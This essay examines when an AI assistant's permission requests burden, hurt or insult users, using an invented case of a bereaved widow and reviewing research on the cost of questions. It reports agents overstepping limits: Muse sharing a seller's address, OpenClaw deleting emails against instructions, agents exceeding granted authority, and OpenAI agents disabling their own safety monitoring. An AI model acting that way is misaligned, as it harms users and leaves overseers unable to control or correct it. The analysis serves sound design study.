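# When an AI Assistant Should Not Ask: Permission Requests That Burden or Offend

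## How a request for permission can itself do wrong

An AI assistant that sends mail, pays bills or books travel for someone usually stops at certain points to ask that person's permission. Developers build in these stops because the software may have misread what the person wants, and because some acts can't be undone. But a request can itself do harm through its timing, its wording or the choice of person to ask, even when the proposed act is sensible. This problem is less familiar than that of an assistant failing to ask.

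In this invented case, a woman's husband died five weeks ago. Her assistant reads her mail, keeps track of the household accounts and can pay or cancel things. She keeps the Jewish Sabbath strictly and does no business from sunset on Friday until nightfall on Saturday. Late on Friday evening, the assistant finds a notice that an online storage plan in her husband's name will renew on Saturday afternoon for $30, refundable for two weeks. Nobody has opened the account since he died. Cancelling would stop the charge but permanently delete some twenty years of the couple's photographs.

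Suppose an assistant sends a woman the obvious message, "Your husband's storage plan renews tomorrow. Shall I cancel it?" She sees it on her phone but isn't free to reply until the next evening, so the question stays on her mind until then. By that time the plan has renewed, and her answer can't prevent it. The message also doesn't mention that cancelling would delete the photographs stored there, so if she had been free to reply, a quick yes would have deleted them.

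### Four kinds of question

People use "asking permission" loosely for several kinds of question, and a complaint about one kind often doesn't carry over to another.

An assistant asks a clarifying question to find out what the user meant. Microsoft's design guideline *Scope services when in doubt* gives the example of an assistant that can place calls and is unsure whom to ring: "Do you mean Bill G. or Bill C.?" Asking can be less trouble than calling the wrong person. A misreading can do much more harm when an agent handles files. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the case of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop."

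A confirmation asks the user to approve a specific step before the assistant takes it, normally within a job the user has already assigned. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, works this way when it shops. Someone can tell it to find a pair of shoes in time for a birthday and close the app. The agent compares sizes and delivery dates, then asks for approval at the checkout. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), every purchase needs its own approval, even if the shopper has already connected the store and saved a way to pay. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that US subscribers to Dots, OpenAI's rival agents, can approve their purchases through ChatGPT Wallet.

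A permission request asks someone to authorise an act before the assistant does it. A confirmation is strictly a narrow case of this, but it is useful to keep the terms separate because a permission request can propose something the user never brought up. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves, though the user had said nothing about the television. "Shall I cancel it?" is also a permission request, since the widow gave no instruction about the storage plan. OpenAI advertises Dots as finding ways to help before anyone asks, so people who use such agents should expect more questions about things they never raised.

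A consent prompt is a fixed request, often required by law, to agree to something such as the use of data. The web page of Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) ends with a cookie notice under which anyone who clicks or navigates the site agrees to the collection of information through cookies. An agent that browses for someone will meet such notices constantly, and somebody has to decide whether it may accept them. The wording is the same for every reader, including those who are bereaved. An assistant can choose when to pass a consent prompt on, but it should generally not rewrite it.

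Choosing settings differs from answering any of these requests. When people connect a mailbox to Muse, they decide whether it may only read their mail or may also send on their behalf, and the choice holds until they change it. This is standing permission, which someone gives in advance for a stated class of acts. It reduces the number of later questions but leaves some doubt about which acts it covers. The widow let her assistant manage the accounts, but it is unclear whether that included permission to close one that holds her wedding pictures.

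### Four ways a question goes wrong

The mildest complaint about permission requests is that answering them takes effort. Microsoft's *Pattern 10A*, which recommends clarifying questions, also warns designers that these questions interrupt the user's flow. Checking what is being approved takes more effort than tapping the button. As GeekRadar points out, an order for the wrong shoe size can show a plausible total, so the shopper should check the item, the seller and the promised arrival date before approving. That is a small piece of work, but a shopper who skips it gets little protection from having been asked. The widow would have more to do, because she would need to find out what the account holds and quite possibly hunt for her husband's password.

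Sometimes a person is not allowed to answer a request at all. A juror may not discuss the trial, whoever brings it up, and a widow who keeps the Sabbath may not do business on Saturday. Making the request easier to answer does not help her, because she may not answer even with a single tap. If the software repeats the question every hour, it pressures her to break her observance to stop the interruptions. If it counts an hour's silence as a yes, it treats her observance as consent she never gave.

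A request for permission can also hurt the person who receives it. Suppose an assistant asks a widow, five weeks after the funeral, whether to cancel her husband's storage plan. Reading the question hurts her, and no reply undoes that, however easy it is to give. How often such questions hurt bereaved people is an empirical matter. Some people also believe that naming a misfortune invites it. For them, just hearing "Shall I add cover in case your father dies before the trip?" is harmful, whatever they answer.

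Finally, asking can imply something insulting. Suppose an assistant that splits restaurant bills asks its user, "Do you intend to pay your share this time?" The user may find this effortless to answer and feel no pain. It is still an insult, because people ask it only when they suspect that the person might not pay. The insult comes from what the question takes for granted, so it doesn't depend, as pain does, on the state of the person who hears it. The widow could also find her question insulting if she takes it to imply that she would close her husband's account to save $30.

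A related fault is asking a question mainly to protect oneself. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants for its Claude models, raises a concern about the effects of teaching a model rigid rules. A model that learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even where this did the person no good, might come to care more about covering itself than about the person. An assistant has much the same fault if it asks the widow about $30 so that the decision will be hers if anything goes wrong.

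A request for permission can take effort to answer, conflict with the Sabbath, cause pain, or insult the person asked, and these problems need different fixes. Shortening the question reduces the effort but doesn't resolve the conflict with the Sabbath. Waiting until Sunday resolves that conflict but may not reduce the pain, which softer wording may ease. An insult can remain however the question is worded or timed, because the person is offended that the assistant thought it needed to ask.

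### The objection is to the question

Cancelling the plan may still be reasonable. By spring the widow might be glad to have closed the account, once someone has copied the pictures. A rough test of whether the problem lies in the request or the act is to keep the act the same and change the question. The assistant could ask on Sunday, ask instead whether she would like a second copy of the family photographs, or ask a son who is handling the estate. If one of these changes removes the objection, the objection was to the timing, the wording or the choice of person rather than to the act.

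Even when asking for permission would be wrong, the assistant may not simply act without it. The widow's grief is a reason not to ask her about deleting the photographs, but it doesn't give anyone authority to delete them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the revision of October 2026, quotes OpenAI's guidance that the model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". This applies even if the assistant is 95% sure that the widow will want the plan closed one day.

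### Act, ask or refrain

The assistant can therefore act (in this case, cancel), ask, or refrain, which means doing neither for now.

At least one commercial agent already uses a similar three-way choice. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a separate system called Sentinel, which controls Muse's access to the internet and to connected services. When Muse suggests an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. The match isn't exact, because blocking an action means deciding against it, whereas an assistant that refrains hasn't decided and may raise the matter later.

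Muse seems to decide whether to ask based on the risk of the act. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* reports that it checks in before sending an email or completing a purchase, but does more "low-risk" tasks without sign-off. Microsoft bases the decision on the system's confidence about what the user wants. Designers should consider not interrupting if confidence is high enough, suppressing the feature altogether if it is extremely low, and asking in between. Neither rule accounts for the state of the person who will receive the question. If only the sum of money mattered, the widow's $30 would be trivial, and if only ambiguity mattered, there would be nothing to clear up. OpenAI's revised Model Spec does give a model grounds for holding back a question. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it, "care" includes attending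 to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms. But this value is too broad to settle when a model should hold back.

An AI assistant can do harm by acting without asking. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that within days of its launch, Muse negotiated a sale for a man on Facebook Marketplace, gave the buyer his address and arranged a pickup without him realising that someone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used authority it already had. In either case, the man would have welcomed another question.

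Refraining can also do harm, which is easier to overlook. Askell and colleagues insist that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe". The widow's case was designed to make refraining look clearly best, because it costs her $30 that she can get back, while acting could lose photographs that she can't. Suppose instead that the card on file has expired, and that if the assistant does nothing, the plan will lapse on Saturday and the photographs will be deleted. Paying with another of her cards would save them, but she hasn't authorised that, and the question would still reach her on a day when she may not answer. Her grief and observance are the same in both versions, but refraining does more harm in the second.

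### Who can check the assistant

Oversight is the ability of responsible people to see, stop and correct what an AI system does. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to respect oversight at least minimally, by not actively undermining the people with proper authority to act as a check on AI systems.

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without working around them. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 Model Spec has a new section on corrigibility that also requires a model to make its actions legible and flag any disagreement with the decisions people make about the model.

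An operator is the business or developer that deploys an AI model to users. Operators often don't watch conversations as they happen, so the user may be the only person who can stop the assistant before it takes a step.

Withholding a question from the widow is more than a matter of manners, because questions are one of the ways she controls the software. Another is a log of what the software has done and plans to do. Meta says that Muse shows people a complete audit trail of both. In such a log, a line like "storage plan: no action, renews Saturday, refundable for 14 days" would let her or a relative reverse the choice on Sunday, without her having been asked about it.

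Four views compete over what an assistant should do in cases like hers:

- The assistant should ask by default before any act that matters, because the person's own answer is the best protection against a mistaken or unauthorised act.
- Every question has a cost, and the assistant should ask only when the answer is likely to be worth more than the asking.
- Some questions wrong the person who receives them, and the usefulness of the answer does not by itself make it acceptable to ask.
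- The assistant should get its permission at a better time or from a better person, whether through standing permission beforehand, through deferred consent (which it seeks after an urgent act, once the person is able to consider it), or from someone else with the authority to answer.

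## The case for asking by default

People who want an assistant to ask by default start from whose decision it is. The storage plan is now the widow's business, so she should decide what happens to it, even if the assistant would have made the same choice. Her answer gives the assistant authority to act as well as information about what she wants. Cancelling the plan without her permission would be meddling in her affairs, even if the assistant correctly predicted that she would agree. This part of the case therefore holds however good models become at predicting what people want.

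The two possible mistakes also differ in how easily people can repair them. If the assistant asks when it should have kept quiet, the widow may be annoyed or hurt, but she can forgive it and tell it to leave the subject alone. If it deletes twenty years of photographs without asking, she can't get them back, even if she forgives it. An assistant that can't tell which mistake it is about to make should therefore ask, because an unwanted question is easier to repair. This argument is strong for deletions, payments and messages to other people, but weak for renaming a file, which the user can reverse in seconds. A sensible version of the view doesn't require asking in that case.

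Another reason to ask by default is that an assistant is badly placed to judge when it can skip the question. It would have to rely on its own reading of the situation, which may be mistaken. If it mistakes the storage plan for a forgotten subscription, it will see no reason to ask the widow about it, just when she most needs to be asked.

Agents do misjudge their authority. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a February 2026 incident involving Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but her real inbox was much bigger, and the agent seems to have lost the instruction to wait while condensing the mail to fit its working memory. It started deleting emails,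 and she had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone.

SmarterArticles also reports an October 2026 study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of test runs. The rate in everyday use could be quite different. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had in two recent cases treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

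Yue's experience supports asking by default but also exposes a problem with it. She had told her agent to ask first, but the rule failed because it existed only as text that the agent had to retain. A default of asking is much more useful when separate software enforces it, as Sentinel does for Muse.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to do

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants its models to ask before every action. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues want the model to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity" and to avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. For example, someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want Claude to rewrite its substance. Users also have a right to make decisions about their own lives, so if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should try to fix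 it that way.

Under the constitution, if Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one it was given, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. By the same reasoning, Claude would tell the widow about the renewal and let her decide what to do. This would still bring up her husband's account, but she wouldn't have to answer.

Askell and colleagues are firmer about pausing. If Anthropic genuinely tells Claude to pause or stop, they want it to comply and voice any disagreement, partly because this "null action" is rarely harmful. This is consistent with their insistence that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe, because here a person has decided that Claude should stop, which isn't the case when an assistant holds back on its own judgment.

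The constitution generally favors good judgment over fixed rules, and its section on helpfulness doesn't list actions that the model must always ask about first. But it accepts that clear rules make sense where errors are so serious that people need to be able to predict what the model will do. A defender of asking could fairly say that deleting irreplaceable files is such a case.

Claude's constitution warns against needless questions mostly indirectly. It rejects help that is "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" and treats excessive caution as just as real a risk as harm. The word "genuine" in its guidance on ambiguity also implies that Claude shouldn't ask about anything a sensible reader could resolve.

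OpenAI made similar choices when it revised its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Mowshowitz, GPT should check with people when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection, or when it finds a new opportunity they might want. It should ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. If a user is about to send an angry email, GPT can mention that they may regret it, but the user decides whether to send it.

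OpenAI objects to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because the model would substitute its own judgment for the person's. It also objects to a model that follows instructions only literally, because such a model is least useful in the cases its users didn't foresee.

Mowshowitz reports two parts of OpenAI's guidance that should reduce the number of questions GPT asks. When a request is ambiguous, GPT should cover all the likely meanings if it can, which often makes asking unnecessary. It should also draw on earlier conversations without generalising too far from them.

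Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change. Users can now override the principle on controlling and communicating side effects, which they couldn't do before. Mowshowitz regrets that change. Someone who favors asking by default need not regret it, as long as users who switch off the checks understand what they are giving up, because they have then made the decision themselves.

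All of this describes the companies' aims. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and Askell and colleagues admit something similar about Claude. The guidance is also thin where it would help most, since Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The widow's case is difficult because two of OpenAI's values conflict. Human agency, which Newsroom America summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, is a reason to ask her, while care is a reason to leave her alone on Friday night.

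### Who loses when an assistant guesses

An assistant that doesn't ask has to guess, and its mistakes affect some users more than others. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) use a mathematical model to work out when a question is worth the user's trouble and who is worse off if the assistant doesn't ask it.

In the model, a user wants something with *n* yes-or-no features, such as a holiday that might include any of *n* activities. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes. A share α of them start out wanting "no" on every feature, and the remaining 1 − α start out wanting "yes". Each preference then flips with probability *p*, which is below one half, because people don't match their group perfectly. A traveller on a tight budget may still want one expensive dinner. The assistant knows α and *p* but doesn't know which group the user belongs to. It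 asks about *k* of the features, learns the true answers, and guesses the rest. If it guesses *B* of them wrong, the user's score is

U = n − k − B

A question therefore burdens the user as much as one wrong guess. Asking about a feature is worthwhile only if the answer also helps the assistant guess other features, because the burden of the question cancels the benefit of getting that one feature right.

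To get the highest average score, the assistant should work out which group the user probably belongs to and assume the user shares that group's tastes. If the groups are the same size and few preferences flip, one question is usually enough. As *p* approaches one half, an answer reveals almost nothing about the other features, and it is better not to ask. When one group is much larger than the other, Park and colleagues show that the assistant can get the best average by asking nothing, whatever the value of *p*.

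Suppose there are ten users and six features, with nine users in the majority and no flipped preferences. If the assistant asks nothing and treats everyone as part of the majority, nine users score 6 and the tenth scores 0, for a total of 54. If it asks each user one question, it learns everyone's group, and all ten score 5 after losing a point for the question, for a total of 50. An assistant that aims for the highest average therefore won't ask, which saves nine people a small effort but gets every feature wrong for the tenth.

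With no flipped preferences, one question is worthwhile under the formula only if *n* times the minority's share is greater than 1. More than ten features have to depend on the answer if the group makes up a tenth of users, and more than a hundred if it makes up a hundredth. So the rarer someone's preferences are, the less likely this assistant is to ask about them.

Park and colleagues then change the goal by adding a parameter, γ, that sets how much extra weight the assistant gives to users who do badly. At γ = 0, only the average matters. Raising γ can justify more questions, but only up to a point, because each question lowers the score of the person who answers it. Asking about every feature would treat all users equally but give them all a score of zero.

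They tested the idea on an existing dataset in which 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked. A program then revealed a person's answers for some of the ten, chosen to be as informative as possible, and guessed the rest. This time each question counted as only 0.3 of a wrong guess. Judged by the average, asking fewer than three questions brought no net benefit, and asking four was best. Stopping at four left considerable inequality, because the guesses favoured majority tastes. With γ at 5 the best number rose to nine, and with γ at 10 it was all ten.

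Park and colleagues were more hopeful in an earlier version of the work, published in 2025, which suggested that an assistant could use its knowledge of the population to pick questions that serve both welfare and fairness. The sushi results are consistent with that for the first four questions, but after that, fairness reduces welfare on average.

This is decent evidence for a fairly narrow claim. The program looked up the answers, so nobody in the test had to stop what they were doing to respond. The model is also about what people like, so it applies directly to clarifying questions but only by analogy to permission requests, which also involve the user's authority. And it assumes that the assistant knows exactly how common each set of preferences is. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a real assistant may have incomplete or biased data, which could easily make its guesses about small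 groups worse.

### Minorities and silence

The model suggests that religious and cultural minorities can also lose from an assistant that asks less, even though they are the people most likely to object to certain questions. Suppose the widow's assistant orders food for visitors without asking her. It goes by what most households order, so it has ham sandwiches delivered on Saturday. A family in the majority would have got roughly what it wanted, but she has to notice the mistake, cancel the order and explain herself. She may have to do much the same next month with another service that guessed in the same way.

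Religious preferences also tend to come together, and a question is most useful when one answer helps predict others. If the assistant learns that the food must be kosher, it can make better guesses about delivery days and the holiday calendar without asking her religion. Park and colleagues point out that people who would dislike being asked whether an email is "polite" may be willing to say whether it should open with a salutation. Similarly, asking "Should the food be kosher?" reveals nearly as much about her as asking her religion, but the purpose is obvious.

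The model is less helpful for deciding when to ask, because it assumes that answering is equally burdensome for every user, which Park and colleagues list as a limitation. A question about sandwiches on a Friday night is trivial for most people, but not for the widow. Most people don't mind answering their phones on the Sabbath, so an assistant that sends questions whenever they come up is still relying on a majority preference, and it can fail her by asking as well as by guessing.

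### If questions aren't free

The main weakness of asking by default is the assumption that a question does almost no harm. Comparing a lost archive with a moment's annoyance sets the worst kind of act against the mildest kind of question. Often the act risks only a small, refundable charge, while the question would be a painful message for a bereaved person to receive. How often such messages hurt people is a matter for trauma research, but the default applies whatever the answer. People who approve many requests in a row may also stop reading them, and approval given without thought protects them very little.

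Asking by default also helps little when the user cannot answer in time. In the version of the widow's case where her card has expired, an assistant that asks by default can do nothing more after it sends the question, and the photographs are gone before she is free to reply.

Defenders of asking by default have a good reply to the complaint that questions burden users. An assistant that decides a question would be too much for the widow has made a decision about her without consulting her, possibly because it assumes she is too fragile to decide for herself. She would also find that decision hard to correct, because users can see needless questions and complain about them or change a setting, but they can't see the questions an assistant decided not to ask. A developer that starts with too many questions will soon hear about it, while one that starts with too few may not find out until something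 has gone badly wrong.

That is a strong argument for asking by default at first. Users can then reduce the number of questions by giving standing permission for one type of action at a time. This approach works less well when a single question is enough to cause harm, because the widow can't tell the assistant never to bring up her husband's accounts until it has already done so.

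## The case for treating each question as a cost

A designer can accept that questions do harm and still want an assistant to ask them when the answer is likely to save the user more than the question takes. On this view, asking is another action that affects the user, and its cost varies with the person and the moment. The same calculation can address both asking too often and asking too rarely. It should stop an assistant from pestering people about renamed files and make it pause before a large payment. The difficulty is estimating the cost, and the designers of recent systems have counted little beyond the user's time and effort.

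### Horvitz's rule for interrupting

The idea is older than language models. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft research program that scanned each email as the user opened it and tried to help with the calendar. If a message proposed lunch on Thursday, LookOut could draft the appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability, p, that the user wanted help.

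Take only the choice between acting and doing nothing. Either can turn out well or badly, depending on what the user wants, so there are four outcomes, and the designer gives each a value from 0 to 1. The expected value of acting is

p × (value of acting when the user wants it) + (1 − p) × (value of acting when the user doesn't)

and the expected value of doing nothing has the same form. At some probability, which Horvitz calls p*, the two are equal, and above it the program should act. Suppose a wanted appointment is worth 1, an unwanted one 0.2, a missed one 0.4, and rightly doing nothing 1. Then p* is about 57%. If an unwanted appointment is worth 0 instead, p* rises to about 63%, so the program needs to be surer before it acts. LookOut asked a question when it was less confident than it needed to be to go ahead.

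Horvitz had a broader idea of the cost of interrupting than most of his successors. In his principles for such programs, he mentioned the cost of "potentially bothering a user needlessly", the option of waiting until an action would be less distracting, and "tasteful default behaviors and courtesies". He wanted LookOut to behave like a courteous butler. If the user ignored its question, it made an apologetic gesture and vanished. But he designed these courtesies by hand, and the formula had no separate term for a question that hurts the user. Doing nothing also did little harm, because the user could always open the calendar without help.

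### Three losses to compare

The widow's case needs a price for doing nothing and a price for the question that goes beyond her time. A simple rule compares three expected losses:

- Acting loses pL, where p is now the chance that the act is a mistake and L is how much harm the mistake would do.
- Asking loses t + qH, where t is the time and effort of answering, q is the chance that the question hurts, and H is how much it hurts if it does.
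- Refraining loses D, the harm from leaving things as they are.

The assistant chooses the option with the smallest loss. One unit is the trouble of answering one easy question, so t = 1. The other numbers are invented. Suppose it is a weekday and the widow can answer. There is a 10% chance that cancelling the storage plan would be a mistake. Copies of most of the photographs exist elsewhere, so a mistake would cause her 50 units of searching and regret. A hurtful question is a loss of 60, and letting the plan renew is a loss of 6, for the charge and the trouble of getting it refunded.

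| Situation | Act | Ask | Refrain | Smallest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies exist, 5% chance that the question hurts | 5 | 4 | 6 | Ask |
| Copies exist, 20% chance that the question hurts | 5 | 13 | 6 | Act |
| No copies exist, 20% chance that the question hurts | 50 | 13 | 6 | Refrain |

If asking has a 5% chance of hurting her, the assistant should ask. At 20%, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.2 × 60 = 13, so the assistant should cancel the plan without asking. If the account holds the only copies and L is 500, the expected loss from cancelling is 50, so the assistant should leave the plan alone.

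High stakes justify a painful question only when doing nothing is dangerous too, contrary to the common intuition that high stakes are reason enough to ask. In the last row, the photographs are worth ten times as much, but a question can save her at most 6 because leaving the account alone already protects them. With the expired card, doing nothing loses the photographs, so D might be 500. Asking would then lose less than doing nothing even if the question were certain to hurt her, since 1 + 60 is far below 500.

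The middle row is harder to accept, because the assistant cancels a plan in her dead husband's name without permission, on the grounds that asking might upset her. The expired card gives a similar result, since a charge to another of her cards can be refunded. If there is a 10% chance that she doesn't want the charge, and an unwanted charge would do her 20 units of harm, the expected harm of acting is only 2 units. Under the rule, the assistant should therefore use a card she never authorised. The rule doesn't account for her authority over her own affairs.

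A defender of the rule can repair this by adding a penalty for acting without authority. A penalty of 10 in the middle row would raise the loss from acting to 15, and the assistant would refrain. Alternatively, the defender can remove acting from the options unless the user has given permission that covers it. This second repair seems better, because with only a penalty, a large enough benefit would still lead the assistant to act without the user's permission. The rule would then be used only to choose between asking and refraining when the assistant has no permission to act.

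The rule also assumes that the answer is correct and comes in time. If the widow taps yes without learning that the account holds photographs, her answer can't prevent a mistake. Asking then loses 4 + 5 = 9 in the first row, the worst of the three choices. (The off-switch game, a model of when a machine should let a person stop it, also depends on the quality of the person's choice.) If the question reaches her after sunset on Friday, the plan renews before she may reply. Even a question with no chance of hurting her would then lose 1 + 6 = 7, against 6 for saying nothing.

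### What recent systems count as a cost

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies Horvitz's approach to language models. The agent lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It calculates how well its best action would do on average if it acted now, then simulates the likely answers to a question and calculates how well it would do after hearing them. The improvement is the value of the question, and the agent asks only if this exceeds a fixed cost, *c*. In tests that included diagnosing illnesses from real doctor-patient chats and shopping from vague instructions, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

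In the first row of the table, a correct answer removes the whole expected loss of 5 from acting, so the question is worth 5. Dong and colleagues define its cost as the user's time and effort. If that makes *c* 1, their agent would ask the widow in all three rows, because raising the chance of hurting her from 5% to 20% doesn't change the calculation. Their agent can also only ask or commit to an action. A designer could add "do nothing" as an action, but Dong and colleagues' tests always ended in a guess, a choice or a purchase.

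Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, looked more closely at the burden of a question. They gave customer-service and shopping agents an interruption budget, a hard limit on optional questions per task. They also scored each question with a formula for the attention it takes:

cost = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Here r is how easy the message is to read and answer, out of 20, and v is how much the agent needs the answer, out of 10. Another language model assigns both scores. A question with r = 16 and v = 8 costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units, and every question costs between 1 and 3 units.

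Across eight models, limits of one, two and three questions cut this cost by 73%, 52% and 36%, respectively. The agents kept between 86% and 94% of the task score they had earned with no limit, but this slightly overstates how well the limits worked, because the agents earned much of that score without asking anything. They kept 49%, 71% and 80% of the extra score that came from asking. Telling agents to ask sparingly, instead of setting a limit, cut the cost by only 16%.

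Some models also asked much better questions than others. On telecom support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Much of the burden people complain about may therefore come from poor questions, which a better model can avoid without any theory of when questions hurt.

The judge's criteria matter for the widow's case. It scores ease by whether the message has a clear purpose, asks one thing, is simple to answer, gives concrete instructions and is short. It scores value by whether the answer is missing from the conversation, impossible to look up, necessary for the task and known to the user. The instructions for shopping tasks are to "Judge necessity, not politeness, tone, or wording quality." The customer service instructions include a label for poor timing, defined as too early or too late for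 the task.

"Your husband's storage plan renews tomorrow. Shall I cancel it?" is short and clear, and only the user can decide. It would probably score close to the minimum of 1 unit, making it about the least burdensome question an assistant can ask. If the operator's policy required confirmation before any deletion, the question would not count toward the budget or the main cost measure, because Zhang and colleagues exempt required exchanges from both.

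Two annotators compared pairs of conversations to check the formula against human opinion. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators found the higher-cost one more tiring in 75% of the answers that picked one. That is reasonable support for a measure of tiredness. But a language model simulated the customers, so no person had to answer the questions, and the annotators judged burden and tiredness, not offence.

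In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) had real people work with an agent whose mistakes were scripted. They studied confirmations during long tasks, where frequent checks waste time but a single early mistake can spoil everything after it. An agent that gets each step right 87.5% of the time has about a 34% chance of finishing eight steps without a mistake. Their method estimates how long the user would spend confirming, finding the first wrong step and waiting for the agent to redo the work. It then places the checks to minimize the expected total time.

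Forty-eight people tried the method on shopping, image editing and a cooking game, and compared it with checking only at the end. Checks along the way cut the average time by 13.54%, from about 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early, but made the task 4.5% longer when it came late. Only a minority felt that the checks disrupted their work, which suggests that people don't always resent being asked.

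The participants, though, were buying pretend office supplies and had no particular reason to find a question painful. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that time is the only burden in their model and suggest adding emotional burdens later. By these they mean the effects of an agent's mistake, such as an email to the wrong person, not the effects of the check itself. Their closest finding to offence is that people wanted few checks on tasks they thought trivial, such as filling a grocery cart, although agents often got those tasks wrong. Scheduling checks by true error rates could therefore annoy people even while saving them time.

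A separate guard model can also decide whether to ask. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, trained a small one to review each step an agent proposes and decide whether to execute it, ask a human or refuse. They used 9,203 labelled steps, about half of them from real office software, such as chat, ticketing and health-records systems, running on made-up data. Two language models proposed the labels, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. The guard chose correctly 91% of the time, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose model they tested. It asked unnecessarily on 5% of the steps it should have executed, and executed 5% of the steps it should have asked about.

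The guard can also adjust its decisions to the user. Chen and colleagues gave it short descriptions of users, some of whom wanted to confirm anything irreversible while others had already approved routine work. On pairs of cases where such a description changed the right decision, the guard's accuracy barely changed (88.4% without the description and 87.0% with it), while Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. This is encouraging because "don't raise my husband's accounts with me this month" is the same sort of information.

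The guard would still have no label that fits that instruction. It assigns labels using fourteen patterns, and the five that call for a question all concern the proposed act: a missing detail, doubtful authority, a serious irreversible effect, an ambiguous target or an unchecked assumption. None concerns the person who will read the question. The "refuse" label covers acts such as stealing passwords or destroying audit records, so it doesn't fit something that should just be left alone for now. Deleting the widow's photographs is serious and irreversible, so under these labels the guard should ask her about it.

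These four systems show that a machine can ration questions by effort and risk, and that doing so saves people time. None of them measures offence or distress.

### A measured price for being asked

Economists have estimated a monetary cost for something closer to H. *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) reports on a door-to-door collection at 7,668 households around Chicago in 2008. The fund-raisers collected for either a well-liked local children's hospital or an unfamiliar charity from another state. Some households had no warning, some found a flyer on the doorknob the day before giving the hour of the visit, and others got the same flyer with a box to tick if they didn't want to be disturbed.

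Warning households of the visit lowered the share who opened the door from a baseline of about 41%, by 9% with the plain flyer and by 23% with the flyer that had the box. If people gave because they enjoyed it, a warning should have raised that share. The plain flyer didn't reduce giving, but the one with the box cut the share of households that gave by 28% for the hospital and 40% for the other charity. Almost all the lost gifts were of $10 or less, and only one household in the study gave by post or online instead. Many of the small gifts had apparently come from people who would rather not have given but disliked saying no.

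To express that dislike in dollars, the researchers ran a second experiment that offered people up to $10 to answer a short survey, which let them estimate how strongly money affects whether people come to the door. For someone who had noticed the flyer, each dollar the visit was expected to cost them lowered the chance of opening the door by about four percentage points. From how much people avoided the fund-raisers, DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that the discomfort of refusing was equivalent to losing $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the other charity. The figure for refusing the survey was $6.20.

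These are large sums for a few seconds of conversation. The same estimates value an hour of these households' time at roughly $80, so refusing the survey was as unpleasant as losing four or five minutes. Measuring only how long the refusals took would miss nearly all of that burden. Half of the people who donated would also have preferred to avoid the visit. On average, the hospital's collection left each household it contacted $1.10 worse off and raised a net 24 cents per household.

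The figures don't transfer directly to software. They measure the discomfort of refusing a person at the door, and most people dismiss a phone message with much less embarrassment. They also concern pressure to agree, which isn't what troubles the widow. The experiment does show that a question can burden people beyond the time it takes, and that this burden can be measured from what they do to avoid it. It also undermines the idea that every question is equally burdensome, since refusing the hospital cost more than twice as much as refusing the other charity.

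### Can anyone estimate H?

A developer could copy the flyer by having an assistant announce the subject of a question, let the user decline to hear it, and record how often people decline. This might work well for questions about budgets or unpaid invoices. It would work badly for the widow. People in Chicago could avoid a fund-raiser because reading the flyer was nearly painless, but reading "I have a question about your husband's accounts" would already hurt her.

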